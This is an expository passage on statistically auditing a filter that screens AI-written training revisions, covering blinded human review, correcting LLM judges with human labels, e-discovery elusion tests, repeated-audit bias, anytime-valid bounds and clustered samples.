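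When an audit covers only accepted revisions, reviewers know the filter's verdict even if the auditors delete the verdict column. Auditors can hide the verdict by mixing in rejected revisions without marking them. In the earlier example, 45% of the rejected revisions are bad, so adding 100 of them to a sample of 373 would raise the share of bad revisions that reviewers see from 1% to about 10%. The auditors would still estimate the bad-acceptance rate from the accepted revisions alone.

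Some machine help improves reviewing. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024) reports an experiment at Google in which a language model highlighted relevant passages for people reviewing harmful content. The reviewers' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Highlights point reviewers to evidence without giving a verdict, but they could draw attention away from faults the model doesn't highlight.

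A blind spot that reviewers share with the filter is harder to deal with, because hiding the filter's verdict doesn't remove it. Suppose 9,000 of the example's 10,000 bad raw revisions have visible faults, such as a rude remark, and 1,000 have faults of omission, such as a missing drug warning. The filter accepts 4% of the first kind and 64% of the second. Reviewers flag 90% of the visible faults and 20% of the omissions.

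| Bad revisions | Visible faults | Omissions | Reviewer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 9,000 | 1,000 | 83% |
| After the filter | 360 | 640 | 45% |

The filter has removed most of the faults that people are good at finding, so auditors who measured sensitivity on unfiltered revisions would plan 360 reviews to rule out a fault rate of 1%, when they need 662. Planted faults should therefore resemble the faults the filter misses. Auditors can collect examples from earlier audits, or create omissions by deleting a necessary warning from a good revision. They should also show reviewers the prompt and the first answer, since a reader who sees only the revision is unlikely to notice what it left out.

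Judge models are known to miss omissions, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) documents this in AI-written clinical notes. It also cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of notes, while an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the automatic reviewer raised many false alarms, and the two percentages alone don't show which. The measured rate also depends on the criterion. When researchers used one judge to look for invented content in the same 100 notes under two different criteria, the measured rate was 35.2% under one and 9.1% under the other.

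### Correcting judge models with human labels

A judge model can read the entire accepted pool, which removes sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. Work from 2025 and 2026 corrects for these mistakes with the Rogan-Gladen method, using the judge's sensitivity and specificity on items labelled by people. Lee and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2025, recommend a small pilot of about ten items of each kind, followed by more labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, about 200 labels narrow the interval to ten percentage points. That is adequate for comparing chatbots but far too wide for measuring a bad-acceptance rate of 1%.

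This method is attractive for audits of rare faults because sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common bad items are. Auditors can therefore measure the judge on a set with many bad revisions, whereas prediction-powered inference normally relies on a random sample that contains few. Lee and colleagues showed that the correction stays unbiased when the measured set and the pool have different proportions of bad items, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an item is good or bad.

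Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how far that condition can fail. He used Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies every error. One judge had a *J* of 0.38 on a Qwen model's biology answers but only 0.09 on a Gemma model's answers to the same questions, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies errors by about eleven. In one comparison, reusing one measurement for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In simulations where *J* differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

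Auditors who have measured the accuracy of a judge or human reviewer on one model's revisions need to measure it again on the next model's, and probably on each risky category. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.56 on ambiguous prompts to 0.71 on harmful instructions.

Other estimators are more stable than the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares that correction with prediction-powered inference and with a related method based on the efficient influence function. The related method estimates how often people call an item bad after each judge verdict, applies those rates to the whole pool, and corrects the result with the human labels. Both alternatives are more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, and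 Fiedler found that prediction-powered inference was also more stable with weak judges. He still recommends treating any method's estimate with more caution when *J* is low.

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or resolve their disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand, and leave modelling human disagreement to later work. If the labels come from the reviewer in the example, who flags 2.8% of a pool with a true rate of 1%, then prediction-powered inference on a random sample will converge on 2.8%, however many revisions the judge reads. The labels used to correct a judge therefore deserve the most careful review in the audit, with two people reading each item independently and a third resolving their disagreements.

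## Which data an audit result speaks for

Even if reviewers make no mistakes, an audit result applies only to the pool of revisions they sampled, as it was when they sampled it. Its stated confidence also assumes that each revision was drawn independently at random. Developers can easily overstep any of these limits when they sort, filter and regenerate data in several rounds.

### The pool that reviewers sampled

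In the running example, the filter discards 20,000 revisions, and 11,000 of them are good. Even if a team reads all 100,000 accepted revisions, it can't calculate from them an upper bound on the number of good revisions that the filter discarded. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved this for relevant documents that a search leaves out, which correspond here to the discarded good revisions.

The proof compares two cases. In the first, the rejected pool has its actual mixture of 11,000 good and 9,000 bad revisions. In the second, the accepted pool is identical, but all 20,000 rejected revisions are good. The team reads the same text in both cases, so any method it uses behaves the same way. In the second case, the only correct upper bound on the number of good rejected revisions is 20,000, so a valid 95% method must return 20,000 at least 95% of the time. It must therefore do the same in the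 first case, where the team learns nothing from that bound.

The same argument works with the pools swapped. Someone who reads every rejected revision and none of the accepted ones can't rule out that all 100,000 accepted revisions are bad. The proof makes no assumptions about the filter. A team that trusts the filter's scores could use them to estimate the errors in the unread pool, but it would have to read some of that pool to check whether the scores are reliable there.

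Lawyers have a standard way to check a discarded pool, called an elusion test. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and software often decides which documents people read. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the unreviewed documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of the unreviewed documents that are relevant.

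On the rejected pool, the test measures the share of discarded revisions that are good. A sample of 300 would contain about 165 good ones, for an estimate of 55% with a margin of about 5.6 percentage points. From this the developers would learn that the filter has thrown away between 9,900 and 12,100 good revisions. The traditional sample in legal work is 2,399 documents, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number. A sample that size has a two-point margin, which is too wide for rare faults but more than adequate here, where about half of the discarded revisions are good.

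Reviewers need samples of both the kept and the removed data to calculate how much good material the filter keeps and how much bad material it lets through. For example, they might read 300 revisions from each and find the average number of bad ones.

| | Accepted pool | Rejected pool |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions in the pool | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Bad revisions among 300 reviewed | 3 | 135 |
| Bad revisions in the pool (95% bound) | at most 2,560 | at least 8,030 |
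| Good revisions in the pool (95% bound) | at least 97,440 | at most 11,970 |

The filter therefore keeps at least 97,440 of 109,410 good revisions (89%) and at most 2,560 of 10,590 bad ones (24%). Each pool's bound fails in at most 5% of audits, so both results hold in at least 90%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine two pools in the same way, and note that auditors may split the risk unequally if they fix the split beforehand.

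The true figures are 90% and 10%, so the second bound is much looser than the first. The second bound is loose mostly because the accepted sample contained only three bad revisions. If reviewers read 3,000 accepted revisions and found 30 bad ones, the bound on the filter miss rate would fall to about 14%.

Discarding good revisions wastes work and can also skew the data that remains. In the earlier example about workplace disputes, every revision was good, but the filter rejected 280 that advised settling and 720 that advised complaining. Revisions that advised complaining made up 72% of the rejected ones but only 30% of all revisions. Reviewers who read a hundred rejected revisions would probably notice this, and would see that the filter was rejecting good advice.

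### What an elusion test leaves out

An elusion test can make a process look better than it is when there are errors outside the discarded pool. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026), on the blog of ACEDS, a trade association for e-discovery specialists, gives a hypothetical case with five million documents. Reviewers had read a million of them and marked 250,000 as relevant. A second check then sampled three groups.

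| Group | Documents | Sampled | Found relevant | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A team that samples only the unread documents assumes that reviewers marked all the others correctly. It would estimate that the process found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had read most of the missing documents and marked them wrongly.

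The post's figures are invented, and its author works for an e-discovery company and advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But the post also describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample suggested that a process had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection suggested it had found 64%. Redgrave explained that the unread documents contained almost nothing relevant, and that the missed documents were ones the contract reviewers had miscoded.

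Lawyers also define the discarded pool in different ways. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan in which the pool for the elusion test included both the documents that no search term had matched and those that people had read and judged irrelevant. This wider definition would have covered the 300,000 documents missing from the narrower test in the hypothetical case.

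Developers face the same choice when a pipeline discards data in several steps. In *Constitutional adapters*, for example, the score thresholds were only one of several causes of loss. A sample of the records below the thresholds would show how many good records the thresholds removed, but it would miss those removed by other rules. To estimate the total loss of good records, auditors need to sample the discards from every step, with a separate stratum for each.

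### Labels that have already improved the filter

Developers usually audit more than once. They read a sample of accepted revisions, notice faults, add a criterion to the filter, run it again and read more. This is a sensible way to improve a filter, but they can't also use the sample that prompted a change to measure how good the new version is.

Suppose reviewers read 300 accepted revisions from the example and find three bad ones. The developers add a rule that rejects all three and also removes another 97 of the 1,000 bad acceptances in the pool. The new filter accepts the other 297 revisions the reviewers read, all of them good. If the developers treated these as a clean audit, they would calculate an upper confidence bound of about 1% on the share of bad revisions. But all 297 would still be good if the rule had removed only the three bad revisions, because the developers wrote it to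 remove them. A sound audit passes a pool with 1% bad revisions at most 5% of the time, whereas this procedure would pass it every time.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even a result of just "pass" or "fail" gives developers information that can shape the next version. Once reviewers have opened an audit, developers can use its labels to design a new version, but auditing that version requires fresh labels or a sequential method they planned in advance.

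An old audit can still support a weaker claim if the new filter only removes revisions from the audited pool, because the number of bad ones can't rise. The first audit put an upper limit of about 2,560 on that number, and the limit still holds, but the rate may rise. If the new filter removes 20,000 revisions, 2,560 bad ones would be 3.2% of the remaining 80,000. The limit no longer applies if the developers add revisions or loosen a criterion.

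### Auditing until something passes

Fresh samples solve only part of the problem, because repeated audits still give bad data more chances to pass. Suppose a pool is bad enough to have only a 5% chance of passing, and each change to the filter produces a new pool that is just as bad. If the developers audit five such pools, each with a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

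| Audits of equally bad pools | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Each audit in the series is valid on its own, but the team stops at the first one that passes and reports only that result.

Lewis and colleagues describe the same habit in legal review. A team stops reviewing when it thinks it has found most of the relevant documents, then samples the rest. If the sample contains too many relevant documents, the team adds it to the software's training data, resumes the review and tests again later. They show that this approach is biased, even when the team accepts only a sample with no relevant documents, because the team is most likely to accept a sample when chance has made it look better than the remaining documents as a whole.

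The bias doesn't depend on anyone tuning the software. Lewis and colleagues consider a collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half of them. Before the review, the team draws a random sample and hides it among the other documents, then stops reading once it has found half of the sample. With a large collection and a sample of ten, the team has read on average only five elevenths (45%) of the collection when it stops. With a sample of 100, the average is 49.5%, so larger samples reduce the shortfall but don't remove it.

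The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% risk of passing a bad pool among the audits. A team that allows itself five attempts can give each one a 1% risk. To rule out a bad-acceptance rate of 1%, each attempt then needs 459 clean reviews instead of 299. A team that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can give the first one a 2.5% risk and halve the risk each time. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts the team makes. The first four attempts need 368, 437, 505 and 574 clean reviews, and each later one needs about 69 more than the last. Either way, the team has to choose the schedule before it sees any results.

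Developers choosing among several score thresholds don't need to divide the risk among them if they audit the thresholds in order, because stricter thresholds always accept fewer revisions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved this for nested searches. The developers first fix a list of thresholds and a limit on the number of bad acceptances. They audit the pool for the strictest threshold, then loosen it one step at a time, stop at the first failure, and keep the last threshold that passed.

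Developers can test a filter's thresholds from strictest to loosest without dividing the 5% risk of error among them, as long as they stop at the first failure. Loosening a threshold can only add bad acceptances, so once one threshold exceeds the limit, all the looser ones do too. To choose any of these, the developers would first have to pass the strictest one that exceeds the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time. A team that instead tries new filters until one passes gets a new chance to be wrong each time. If the candidate filters can't be ordered this way, the team has to divide the risk among them. Certifying ten filters for a rate of 1% then takes 528 clean reviews each.

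### Bounds that hold whenever reviewers stop

Reviewers may also want to check the bound as they read and stop once it is low enough. An ordinary 95% upper bound doesn't allow this. If *p* is the pool's true rate and *U*ₙ is the bound after *n* reviews, the ordinary method guarantees, separately for each *n* fixed in advance, that

P(*p* ≤ *U*ₙ) ≥ 95%.

A confidence sequence gives a stronger guarantee:

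P(*p* ≤ *U*ₙ for every *n* at once) ≥ 95%.

In at least 95% of audits, every bound is correct, so reviewers can stop at any point, for any reason, and report the current bound. Statisticians call such bounds anytime-valid.

One construction treats each review as a bet against a particular rate *p*. The reviewers start with a stake of 1 and choose a lower rate, *q*, before the audit. They multiply the stake by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) after each good revision and by *q*/*p* after each bad one. If the true rate is *p*, the average multiplier is

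(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) + *p* × *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*) + *q* = 1.

So the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality, a stake of 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is above *p*, the game is worse than fair and the chance is no higher. Reviewers can therefore rule out *p* as soon as the stake reaches 20. To get the whole sequence of upper bounds, they run the same bet against every rate above *q*. The upper bound at any moment is the lowest rate they have ruled out.

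With *p* at 1% and *q* at 0.1%, the stake reaches 20 after 332 clean reviews, or after 587 reviews if one of them is bad. The corresponding fixed-sample plans need 299 and 473, but they don't let reviewers stop at any time. The guarantee holds for any choice of *q*, but a poor choice makes the bound looser. With ten bad revisions in 1,000, for example, a *q* of 0.1% gives an upper bound of about 4%, while the ordinary bound is 1.7%. Reviewers who expect a rate near 1% should choose a higher *q* or average several stakes with different values of *q*, since the average is also a fair game.

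The running product is the same as in sequential sampling, but without the limit at which a pool fails. It applies to one pool and one version of the filter. If the developers change the filter halfway through, they need a new sequence with its own share of the 5% risk.

### Revisions of the same prompt

If the model misunderstands a prompt when it writes a critique, the error will probably carry into every revision, so revisions for the same prompt tend to fail together. Reviewers may still prefer to read them together, because they then read the prompt only once. In Bai and colleagues' method, each prompt produced four revisions, one per round.

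As before, a verdict counts as 1 or 0 and has variance *s*² = *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose the reviewers read *m* revisions of each prompt, and the verdicts on any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of the total for one prompt is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*²:

*ms*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*rs*² = *ms*² × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If the verdicts were independent, the variance would be *ms*². The factor by which it grows is the design effect:

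design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Different prompts are independent, so the variance of the estimated rate grows by the same factor. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would be equally precise.

If reviewers read five revisions of each of 60 prompts and *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 300 reviews then give about as much information as 100 independent reviews. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

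| Revisions read per prompt | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 273 | 200 | 150 |
| 5 | 214 | 100 | 60 |
| 10 | 158 | 55 | 30 |

When *r* is 1, all revisions of a prompt get the same verdict, so the sample gives only as much information as reviewing one revision per prompt.

The effect on a zero-failure plan depends on how the faults cluster. Suppose only about 2% of prompts have bad revisions, and about half of the revisions of those prompts are bad. The overall rate of bad revisions is then about 1%, and the correlation between revisions of the same prompt is about 0.5. A sample of five revisions from each of 60 prompts would contain no bad ones, and so pass the pool, about 31% of the time. Reviewers who ignored the clustering and treated the 300 revisions as independent would calculate that risk as 4.9%.

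If reviewers have read the revisions grouped by prompt, they can still get a safe bound without knowing *r*. The share of bad revisions can't be larger than the share of prompts with at least one bad revision. If each prompt in the pool has five revisions and all five are clean for 60 random prompts, the 95% upper bound on both shares is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. Treating the 300 reviews as independent would give 1%.

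### Sampling prompts first

It is better to avoid the problem when drawing the sample. Reviewers can draw prompts at random and read one random revision from each, so that 300 reviews cover 300 prompts. If some prompts have more accepted revisions than others, each prompt's chance of being drawn should be proportional to its number of accepted revisions. Otherwise the sample overrepresents revisions from prompts that have only a few.

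Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use the same method for a related problem. A program generates several variants of each document, such as paraphrases, and auditors want to know how often a search misses them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari draw one variant at random from each group, so the exact binomial bound still applies. With 300 groups and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.2% at 97.5% confidence. Averaging over all the variants and applying a general-purpose inequality would put the bound 7.8 percentage points above the observed rate.

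A simple random sample of individual revisions needs no correction either. The formulas for sampling from a fixed pool hold no matter how the bad revisions cluster, because the computer picks each revision without regard to its prompt. In a pool of 100,000 revisions from 20,000 prompts, a sample of 300 would contain only about two pairs that share a prompt. The design effect arises when reviewers take several revisions from each prompt they draw.

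Reading two revisions per prompt can still make sense if prompts take a long time to read. When *r* is 0.5, it is more efficient than reading one only if a prompt takes more than twice as long to read as a revision. That could be true of a long conversation or a legal document, but it is unlikely for a short question.

### When to remove duplicates

Duplicates are an extreme case of revisions that fail together, since identical texts should always get the same verdict. Developers should draw the audit sample from the data the model will train on. If they plan to remove duplicates before fine-tuning, they should do so before sampling. Otherwise, they should keep every copy in the audited pool.

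Suppose one bad revision appears 500 times in a pool of 100,000, or 0.5% of the pool. A random sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of containing at least one copy. If the developers remove the extra copies before sampling, the sample will almost certainly miss the one that remains, but the model will also train on it only once. Auditing the pool without duplicates and then training on the pool with them is a mistake. Removing repeats from the sample after drawing it is also a mistake, because three copies of a bad revision in the sample are evidence that the pool contains many.

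A fresh random sample gives a valid result for the current pool, even if it includes revisions of prompts that the developers studied while improving the filter. But the filter may handle those prompts unusually well, so the result could overstate how well it will do on the next batch. To measure performance on future data, developers should set aside a random group of prompts, along with any close paraphrases, before they start work on the filter, and read the revisions of those prompts only after they have finalized the criteria.
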